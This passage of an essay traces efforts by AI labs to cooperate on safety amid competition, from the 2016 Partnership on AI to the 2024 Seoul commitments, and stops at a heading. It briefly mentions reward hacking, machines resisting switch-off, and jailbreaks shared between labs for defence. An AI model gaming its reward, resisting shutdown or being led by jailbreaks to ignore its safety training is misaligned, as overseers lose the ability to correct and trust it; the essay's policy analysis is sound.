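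OpenAI still promises wide access, but in a different form. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says OpenAI wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He calls the company's earlier worry about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to release systems gradually so that society can adapt. In 2015, OpenAI proposed to share research and patents, which other developers could build on. Selling access to a model spreads its use but leaves control with the company, so it protects less against the dominance that Altman and Musk originally feared.

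### A partnership and a principle

In September 2016 Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI to discuss good practice in AI with researchers and civil society groups. Its first co-chairs were Suleyman and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel. OpenAI soon joined. The companies could now meet regularly in a forum none of them owned, but membership did not oblige them to slow down or reveal unreleased systems.

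The Partnership later started a public database of AI incidents, drawn largely from press reports. The database helps people learn from accidents that reporters have noticed, but it can't replace a lab telling its competitors about a failure that only its own staff have seen.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 principles that resulted. One of them, "Race Avoidance", is that groups building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever all signed the principles, so people from both sides of the main rivalry of the day had publicly accepted this one.

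The principle does not specify what a lab must do to comply. There were no agreed safety standards, and no one was responsible for deciding what counted as cooperation. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) reports the views of several academics. Susan Craw, an AI professor, expected cooperation to be hard to police except through people accepting the principle. The philosopher Susan Schneider was concerned about companies and countries with a stake in secrecy. Patrick Lin, another philosopher, thought researchers would have to develop a cooperative culture first.

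Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, argued that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to oneself. But a group that wants no special benefit may still race because it thinks its rival will handle AGI worse, a motive OpenAI's founders had already stated. Such a group already thinks it is acting for everyone, so appeals to unselfishness won't persuade it. It needs evidence that the rival can be trusted.

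Musk gave a more commercial reason, which Conn also quotes. He said that if your competitor is racing towards AI and you aren't, "they will crush you". He endorsed the principle in the same year. The two positions are consistent if companies have no choice but to race, as he apparently believed, but in that case a principle without enforcement would not let them stop.

Conn also observed that the Partnership consisted mainly of Western organisations while Chinese companies were trying to catch up. Baidu became its first Chinese member in 2018 and left in 2020. A California resolution from 2023, available on LegiScan, quotes the Asilomar principle word for word, but by then the leading labs were no longer following it and were releasing competing products within weeks of one another.

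### Early joint research

Cooperation on research went better. In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that academics would work on a safety problem if somebody described it in plain English. The paper did so, using a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

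1. Side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
2. Reward hacking. Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
3. Oversight. It needs to learn what people want without asking them about every object it might throw away.
4. Safe exploration. It should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. New conditions. Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

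Researchers could study all five with existing machines, so the paper also answered Pei Wang's claim that safety work must wait until people know how to build an AGI. But solutions for a cleaning robot may not work for a system more intelligent than its designers, the kind of system that worried Yudkowsky.

The following year OpenAI and DeepMind went further and ran experiments together. Paul Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which tackled the problem of giving a machine a goal that people can recognise but can't write down. Their method repeats three steps:

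1. A program tries out actions in a game or a simulated robot, and a person watches two short clips of the results and picks the better one.
2. A neural network learns to give each moment of a clip a score, so that clips people prefer get higher totals.
3. The program practises to raise its score, which produces new clips to compare.

If two clips have totals *A* and *B*, the network predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability *e*<sup>*A*</sup>/(*e*<sup>*A*</sup> + *e*<sup>*B*</sup>), where *e* is about 2.718. With totals of 3 and 2, the prediction is 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training adjusts the network's scores. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. On several tasks, the program learned well although people judged less than 1% of its behaviour.

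Fortune (2017) mentioned this collaboration when it reported on a new set of safety tests from DeepMind. The tests covered two problems from *Concrete Problems*, side effects and changed conditions, and also whether people could switch a system off. Rival labs had therefore begun to share a list of problems as well as a method.

These papers show that competitors could do useful safety research together, even though they had started out two years earlier by fighting over staff. However, the circumstances were favourable because neither lab had a major product to protect, some of the researchers already knew one another, and both labs meant to publish the results anyway. The work took some staff time, but neither lab gave up a lead.

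The second paper came from a joint safety project, but its method also advanced capabilities. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make language models follow instructions, and released one as ChatGPT in November 2022. People found the model far more useful because it did what they asked, and it became the most important commercial product in the race that safety advocates had wanted to avoid.

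### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a much more demanding promise in its charter, published in April 2018. It said it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

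A rival that believed this could, for example, spend six months on tests without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it, and OpenAI's staff could help with the tests. OpenAI had also stated a probability and a period of time, whereas the Asilomar signatories had agreed only to cooperate.

But OpenAI's own leaders, not an outside judge, would decide whether another project shared their values, cared enough about safety and was likely to succeed soon. If they decided that it met those conditions, they would have to give up their own attempt to build AGI first. The obvious candidate in 2018 was Google's DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders had set up their lab because they didn't want Google to build AGI first.

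Even honest judges would struggle to estimate a competitor's chances of building AGI, because they would need to know its unpublished results and agree on what AGI was. The charter's definition, which depends on "most economically valuable work", leaves plenty of room for argument.

The clause would also be harder to apply in a close race, when it was most needed, than after OpenAI had already lost. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 55%. The rival passes the suggested threshold, but OpenAI can reasonably deny that the rival will get there first. In the same charter, OpenAI committed to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it believed safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The better it kept that commitment, the less often it would be clearly behind.

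The suggested trigger might also come too late. If lawyers and managers began negotiating then and took six months, there would be about a 16% chance that the AGI was built before they finished. This assumes an even chance of success over two years, with the same chance in every month. Trust would be hardest to establish at that stage, because labs can punish a broken promise when they expect to deal with each other again, but a lab that broke this one and won might have little to fear.

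OpenAI soon described cooperation in more modest terms. When it presented the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, it said that developers cooperate by taking suitable precautions, "not by ceasing to compete". OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the clause does not appear in Altman's 2026 principles. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. This is broader than the old promise in that it could apply in a close race and doesn't depend on a forecast. It is also weaker, because Altman expects to collaborate but does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish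 first. He promises to be open about changes to the company's principles but does not explain this one.

In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it was guided by the new principles, while the charter remained on its website. OpenAI has never announced that another project met the clause's conditions. It has neither used the clause nor openly withdrawn it, so rivals have little reason to rely on it.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

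Anthropic looks like the kind of project the clause was written for. Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues who shared his concern about safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became a direct competitor to OpenAI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the reasoning behind Anthropic. He had come to think that the danger from AI depended on how people built and governed it, so a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's AI as well as its own. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives three ways it could work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match them. Detailed public accounts of the risks help society oversee the whole industry.

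He stresses that this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. In his main example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

The aim, in Askell and colleagues' terms, is to raise the payoff for being careful. The mechanism should work best for practices that job candidates and customers can see and care about, such as a published policy, and less well for internal precautions that only a lab's staff could check. Amodei has an interest in the conclusion, and his examples don't show how much rivals would have improved without Anthropic. Some imitation is easy to see. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous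 capabilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its AI. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's model, Claude. Customers rewarded the refusal, as Amodei's theory predicts, but the military still found a supplier. Mallaby concluded that if one or two labs are safe and the other eight are not, "you haven't improved global safety". That goes too far, because two fewer careless labs is some improvement, but he is right that a refusal achieves little when a competitor will take the contract.

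Amodei acknowledges that in the race to the top, a company in the lead can pull others up more effectively, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, though he believes its record supports the strategy. By November 2026 he was also calling for slower development.

### The cost of another racer

Critics object that every lab founded to make the race safer has also joined it. In the 2013 model, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67% when teams are fully hostile and their capabilities differ by at most 1. The right way to judge this objection is by Amodei's standard, which is whether the total risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

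Suppose four labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 18.5%. A fifth, more careful lab then enters with a 2% chance of its own. To offset the risk it adds, it must persuade the other four to reduce their chances to about 4.5% each. If its example brings them down to 4%, the total falls to 16.8% and founding the lab was worthwhile, but if they improve only to 4.8%, the total rises to 19.5%. These figures don't include any speeding up of the field, which would make the new lab's task harder.

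The release of ChatGPT suggests that this missing effect can be large. According to *Book review*, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a product like ChatGPT. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in response. Anthropic had built such a product but was not about to release it. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hassabis told him that this was war, and Google merged its two AI labs to catch up.

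Anthropic's restraint therefore did not slow the race, because its presence alone alarmed OpenAI. OpenAI's false belief about its rival sped up the race, as false beliefs about Soviet missiles had in the late 1950s. A phone call between the two companies might have corrected the belief, if OpenAI had believed the answer. The founders had made large promises about the last stage of AGI development, but they had no reliable way to tell each other what they were currently doing.

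Defenders of these labs reply that others would have built AGI anyway. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* disputes this, noting that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, and that Musk and Altman started their rivalry with DeepMind for reasons unrelated to China.

The reply is more convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI. In 2015 DeepMind was far ahead, and Mallaby calls OpenAI its first rival, so OpenAI's founders gave up a real but uncertain chance of a single careful project to avoid the dangers of having only one. By 2021 several well-funded companies were already competing, and the race would have continued without Anthropic. But the argument that a more careful lab should enter can be repeated indefinitely, because each new group of founders can believe it would be more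 careful than the labs already racing.

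## 2017 to 2021: Counting AGI projects and bringing them together

In theories of AGI races, the danger depends on how many groups are competing and how hostile they are to one another. In 2017 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a non-profit research group, began the first attempt to list all the groups pursuing AGI and record what they did about safety. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies powerful new technologies, also began holding yearly meetings where people from AI labs and safety organisations could talk.

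### Two surveys

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 projects, using only public material. Baum went through eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, 11 earlier surveys of the technology and two online lists, and ran keyword searches. He recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals and any military connections, as well as whether it published its code and how far it engaged with safety.

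Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 projects in 37 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) had also searched the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing website GitHub, and followed up suggestions from readers.

Better searching explains nearly all of the rise from 45 projects in the 2017 survey to 72 in the 2020 survey. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 24 had already been running in 2017. Adding these and one other missed project, which had since stopped, brings the 2017 total to 70. Over the three years, 13 projects became inactive and 15 began.

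Companies ran 45 of the 72 projects, at least in part, and universities ran 15. Most of the projects were small. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

### Who worked on safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues called 18 projects active on safety because they had dedicated work under way. Another 12 acknowledged the problem without doing such work, and four dismissed it. There was too little public information to judge the other 38. In the table, the 30 projects in the first two groups count as engaged with safety.

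| Type of institution | Projects | Engaged with safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate only | 42 | 19 | 45% |
| Academic only | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Non-profit only | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Mixed, government or none | 13 | 3 | 23% |

Both surveys concluded that academic projects paid less attention to safety than corporate ones, probably because their aims differed. In 2020, 12 of the 15 academic projects said they wanted to advance knowledge, while 26 of the 45 corporate ones said they wanted to benefit humanity. People who pursue AGI as an intellectual goal may see building it as worthwhile in itself and think less about what happens afterwards. Pei Wang's project, NARS, was among the exceptions. Wang had debated safety with Muehlhauser in 2012.

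By 2020 the gap between the corporate and academic shares was too small to support much of a conclusion. One more engaged project would have raised the academic share to 46%, just above the corporate one. An obvious candidate is AIXI, a mathematical account of an ideally intelligent machine, which Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University led. The survey has no finding on AIXI's engagement with safety, but Hutter had already co-written *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which covers the known safety problems and the research on solving them.

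A similar question arises over AIBrain, a company whose chief scientist was Steve Omohundro, one of the first people to argue that machines might resist being switched off. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not count his earlier safety research, because he hadn't done it for AIBrain. If they had counted both men's work, the shares would have been 48% for companies and 46% for universities.

### A concern and an opening

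Fitzgerald and colleagues worried that most projects showed no sign of working on safety, and that companies might put profit first. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, but the other companies had good reason to mention nobler goals, so what they stated is weak evidence of their motives. Baum and his co-authors thought review boards might help at universities, but a university's board has no power over a company.

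They also thought the projects could cooperate. Many shared broad goals, and most were in the United States or allied countries, where governments could more easily agree on rules. Some had staff, parent organisations or research in common. For example, Hutter was on leave at DeepMind, and DeepMind was still doing safety research with OpenAI. Nine projects involved China, and six of those also involved the United States. Nine projects had military connections, mostly for basic research, and there was no sign of a large government programme to build AGI.

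These are real advantages, though the agreement on goals helps less than it seems to. DeepMind and OpenAI were rivals even though both said they wanted to benefit humanity.

An agreement among all 72 projects would not have bound outsiders who used their published code. Thirty-three projects put at least some of their code online, and five more offered it on request. Published code was also a weak point in Goertzel and Pitt's case for open development.

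### What the counts missed

Public documents do not reliably show whether a project worked on safety. Some projects may have done so privately, and others may have advertised a concern they did not act on. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English and acknowledged that other researchers might classify the same evidence differently. They treated their count of 72 projects as a minimum because at least six of the projects running in 2017 had no public presence that year.

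The survey's most important omission was projects that worked only on deep learning and did not say they were trying to build AGI. It left these out deliberately because there were too many to examine one by one. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look very different. They searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba and Amazon and found none, but both companies now develop large AI models.

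Counting projects also gave a hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind. That became more misleading as the most capable systems needed enormous amounts of computing power. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave three examples of leading companies that aimed to build AGI: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which was founded after the 2020 survey collected its data.

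A few very large developers are easier to bring together than 72 scattered projects, but they have far more money at stake than most of the groups Baum counted. The surveys document well how varied the field was around 2020, but they are little help in identifying which groups would need to cooperate a few years later.

### The Foresight meetings

Foresight held its first meeting on AGI strategy in San Francisco on 10 August 2017. The 22 participants included researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Duettmann (2017) reports in *Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy* that the organisers wanted to start a conversation more than to reach agreement. Participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from zero to 80 years. Those who said zero thought that civilisation was already a superintelligence, or that a primitive AGI already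 existed.

They also considered whether to hurry to build AGI. One argument for hurrying, like Goertzel and Pitt's, was that an early AGI would run on weaker computers. Another was that the world would be in danger for as long as anybody could launch an AGI. A careful group might therefore build a limited system just powerful enough to stop a hostile group from taking over, and refine it later. This would replace a continuing danger with a single dangerous moment, when the group switched its system on. The same argument would also give every group that considered itself careful a reason to race.

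Participants at the 2017 meeting also discussed a global council on AI safety. They saw that its decisions would lack force unless members had a reason to obey them. They thought a council might ban certain kinds of AI, such as programs that rewrite themselves, but that inspectors would find software much harder to monitor than hardware.

About 50 people took part in 2018, including Baum, Armstrong, Shulman, Tallinn and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva, Armstrong and colleagues (2018) recommended that rivals begin with concrete, low-stakes issues, so that they would have habits and channels to use when the stakes were higher. They cited Baum's first survey as evidence of a "relatively cooperative" field. They also found AGI harder to control than nuclear weapons, because it promises profits,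 may need fewer resources, and looks much the same in civilian and dangerous uses.

Duettmann and colleagues gave a more practical explanation of why safety research lagged. Researchers need clear results to win jobs and grants, and it is easier to show that a system has become more capable than that it has come closer to human values. Leading journals and conferences had also given safety little attention. They wanted senior researchers to break the subject into smaller problems that junior colleagues could make progress on, and suggested presenting safety as a branch of security. A lab could take either step without waiting for its rivals, and its rivals would benefit too.

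The third meeting, on 20 June 2019, again drew about 50 people. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, describe several proposals:

- Brian Tse of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI wanted a new body to connect Chinese and foreign developers, through partnerships between labs and meetings of experts. No such channel existed for reducing AI risks.
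- A session on publishing, prompted by OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model, suggested that papers include a section on unintended consequences and that a panel of outsiders help researchers foresee misuse.
- Pindar Wong, who worked on blockchains in Hong Kong, proposed that AI chips produce a digital token as proof of training. A sudden jump in the number of tokens would warn everyone that some project was pulling ahead.

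Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reported on more than two dozen ideas from his institute's meeting in Puerto Rico earlier that year. One of the most developed was a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AGI company to share profits above some very high level, which might make the sharing that Bostrom had discussed more credible. Another was a government-funded research centre where countries would develop AI for health together, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. At least a dozen ideas lacked a leader or an institution to house them. Aguirre thought the main shortage was of capable people to run projects. Ideas were plentiful, and his institute had a list of over 1,000 possible volunteers.

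Yampolskiy and Duettmann then edited a special journal issue, *Artificial Superintelligence*, on the argument that coordination would let developers slow down when they needed to. The Partnership on AI, which had sent staff to the 2019 meeting, took on the work of consulting researchers about publication. GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build AGI, ran a similar effort. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership describe a workshop GoodAI helped organise in Tokyo in October 2017 and an international challenge, due to open the following January, for ideas on avoiding a race. Foresight Institute planned a fourth meeting for March 2020 and accepted applications for the first time.

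The meetings introduced people from rival labs to one another, which Askell and colleagues later counted as a way to build trust. But most attendees were already concerned about safety. The 38 projects whose position the 2020 survey couldn't establish were a harder audience, as were executives who might have to delay a product.

### Yudkowsky and Critch on gloom

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of invited people in an online chat, in which everyone else was anonymous. He called the situation "incredibly grim". The main obstacle, in his view, was technical, because nobody knew how to make a powerful AI reliably do what its builders intended. Coordination between a handful of labs would not be enough to make up for that. He expected events to go roughly like this:

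1. One lab, probably DeepMind, learns how to build an AGI that becomes more powerful when it gets more computers. The lab sees the danger and limits its power.
2. Within about a year, another group builds the same thing or steals it. If that group is as careful as Anthropic, it may hold back too.
3. In another two years or so the technology reaches Facebook, intelligence agencies and people working at home.
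4. Somebody turns up the power, and everyone dies.

If each group that has the technology is 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three groups but only 21% with 30. Even a fully successful agreement among the first three labs may not change the result, because a later group may not hold back.

One participant replied that nobody wants an AGI that kills everyone, so competitors would stop if they understood the danger. Yudkowsky answered that many of them would not believe in the danger and would go ahead because the project seemed exciting or profitable. The participant also suggested that a careful group could use a safe AGI to stop the others, much as people at the 2017 Foresight meeting had proposed. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI strong enough to do this would be too hard to make safe in the two years or less before the next group caught up.

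Another person asked about making the public afraid of AGI research. Yudkowsky doubted that a delay of three months or two years would help if everyone then died, and feared that governments would respond by building AGI themselves. A participant pointed out that public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this opposition had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the work to other countries.

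He still wanted labs to cooperate. He hoped they would publish less, since each paper brought AGI closer for everybody, and would let researchers keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotion. If several labs had an AGI, he wanted them to avoid an arms race.

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who had attended the 2019 Foresight meeting, objected to the tone. Yudkowsky recorded Critch's point in a preface to the published conversation, writing that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling because people who think coordination is impossible won't try.

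The stag hunt described earlier shows how this could happen. In that game, a lab does better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other lab will be careful too. Suppose two labs are each 70% sure of this, and a respected expert's pessimism lowers that to 60%. Each lab now expects to do better by going fast, so the expert's prediction comes true, though the labs would have cooperated without it.

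Critch's argument works only if the labs are already willing to cooperate when others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pessimistic forecast would not change the labs' choices. A latecomer who sees no danger would not be restrained by an optimistic one. False optimism can also do harm, because a lab that trusts a careless rival may give up its lead for nothing.

Yudkowsky largely accepted the point as it applied to the leading labs. He wrote that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that he was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread further. He advised anyone who felt the same way to work with Hassabis, or whoever was in front, without being too picky. He thought that even if the world ended a year later, that was better than its ending at once.

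## 2023 to 2025: Industry forums, common commitments and shared tests

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. No lab stopped, but over the next two years the largest developers founded an industry body and signed common safety commitments, and two of them tested each other's models.

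### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a public and verifiable pause, during which labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules. If the labs did not act quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported that it also called for liability rules, more public money for safety research and new regulators. More than 1,100 people signed in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

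The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that labs could continue their other research and people could keep using existing systems. The signatories quoted a recent OpenAI statement that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and wrote that this point had come. Altman disagreed, telling an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, but said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5.

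The pause would have hurt some labs much more than others. OpenAI was well ahead, and competitors took about a year to release models as good as GPT-4. They could have spent the six months catching up without violating the pause, and OpenAI would have lost about half its lead. Days before the letter, Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers…*, reported Altman's concern that other developers would be less careful.

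No one could have checked compliance either, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and the computing power behind it secret, so other labs did not know exactly where the limit lay. Musk signed the letter, then announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The commercial obstacles have grown since then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and reports that American labs and officials fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone.

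Some critics asked what anyone would do with six months. Some safety research needs stronger systems than those that exist, as Goertzel and Wang had argued, and a pause gives no extra time for it. Labs could also have bought chips and improved their methods during the pause, then trained their next models faster. If half of normal progress came from such work, a six-month pause would have delayed the next generation by only three months. Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little.

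Writing safety rules does not require a stronger model, which weakens the objection. In the six months after the letter, seven American companies made safety promises to the White House, four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic published its policy tying safeguards to capabilities. The labs evidently had useful work to do, but they did it while still competing and did not agree on conditions under which they would all stop.

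### What experts wanted from the labs

Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists on what AGI labs should do to reduce risk. They invited 92 people from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 proposed practices. Support reached 98% for several practices that a lab can adopt without its rivals' cooperation, such as assessing risks before release and allowing third-party audits of its models. Respondents were more divided on some practices that involve other labs or hold back a release.

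| Practice | Agree | Disagree | Neither or don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 4% | 4% | 51 |
| Share information about security threats and incidents with other labs | 92% | 0% | 8% | 38 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine powerful models before release | 59% | 15% | 26% | 39 |
| Avoid releasing a model much more capable than any existing one | 57% | 16% | 27% | 37 |
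| Tell other labs before releasing a powerful model | 42% | 13% | 45% | 38 |

The 92% support was for a lab pausing if it finds a danger in its own model, whatever its competitors are doing, and not for the open letter. Lab employees supported such a pause less than other respondents, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, though the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues called the feasibility of a coordinated pause an open question.

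Few respondents opposed telling rivals about a release, but nearly half had no clear view. Schuett and colleagues suspected that labs might already do this, because OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day. This is weak evidence, since a company may also time a launch to draw attention away from a competitor's. One respondent proposed that labs tell each other the size of their computing clusters and their training plans, to correct false impressions. This might have helped in 2022, when OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a rumour about Anthropic.

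Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves and probably favoured people they knew. Those who replied may have been more concerned about safety than those who did not, and about half worked at AGI labs. The statements were abstract, and the survey did not ask for reasons. Respondents who agreed that labs "should" do something were not committing their employers to do it.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", meaning races that make developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, level with the highest-rated risks.

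On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and about a 7% chance if they added "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The equivalent estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell by proportionally less, from 21.5% to 12%. The experts therefore seem to regard competitive dynamics as one of the easier dangers to reduce.

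Saeri and colleagues left the safeguards undefined, so some experts may have imagined regulation while others imagined agreements between labs, and the study does not establish how to reduce the risk. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, so the percentages are not forecasts of mass death. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. For most of the 24 risks, the experts held AI developers and public authorities mainly responsible. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition can weaken both at once, because companies under pressure may lobby for looser rules.

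### The Frontier Model Forum

In May 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits published a framework for testing models for extreme risks. Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) suggested it could become the basis of an industry-wide effort. Two months later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote safety research, common standards and independent evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

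Members must publicly acknowledge AI's risks, support safety research and commit to the Forum for at least three years, according to a copy of its membership terms on Longterm Wiki. They must also have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. Each company decides whether to use this process, and the Forum cannot order a delay.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes much of its work as short technical briefs. In early 2025 it published one on how to set risk thresholds and another on how to report tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. Common methods make companies' safety claims easier to compare. The Forum also set up a fund for outside safety research with a little over $10 million from its members and philanthropists. By comparison, Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

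The founders wanted the Forum to provide a secure way to share information about risks, but members took 20 months to sign an agreement. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum explains that it had spent the previous year working out with members' experts and lawyers what companies could share. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

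- Vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training.
- Threats, such as attempts by criminals or hostile states to misuse or attack a model.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning new abilities that could cause serious harm.

The Forum reports in its *Progress Update* that members have since shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and that it has used these exchanges to write guidance on questions that could help with either legitimate research or an attack. Jailbreaks are easy to share because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so a company that passes it on gives its rivals little advantage and can expect similar warnings in return. Reporting a new capability is harder because it also shows competitors how far the company has got.

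In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked for clearer rules and protections for companies that share information, partly because of competition law. The Forum also described developers voluntarily telling a government agency about a new capability or early results of internal tests. Officials might then learn of a danger that a company would hesitate to describe to its rivals. But when sharing is voluntary, companies choose what to disclose, and they have the most reason to withhold their most embarrassing failures.

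### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the Forum's members, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, so the group was much broader than the Forum. They promised to:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them.
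3. Explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Refuse to develop or release a model at all if they could not do so.
5. Publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The fourth promise came closest to what the pause letter's signatories had wanted, because it could oblige a company to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, so one may accept a risk that another considers intolerable. If one company stops to fix a problem, the promise does not require the others to wait.

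The fifth promise is the easiest to check. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories, so about 60% of signatories had kept the promise. The frameworks varied in quality. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to models it was not yet developing. It promised a final version within three months but took six months to deliver it.

There is less evidence about the other promises, because companies make most of the relevant decisions internally. Anthropic's framework did affect a release in May 2025, when the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments,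 and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments are worded loosely enough for both sides to defend their positions, which is a flaw in promises meant to reassure competitors.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

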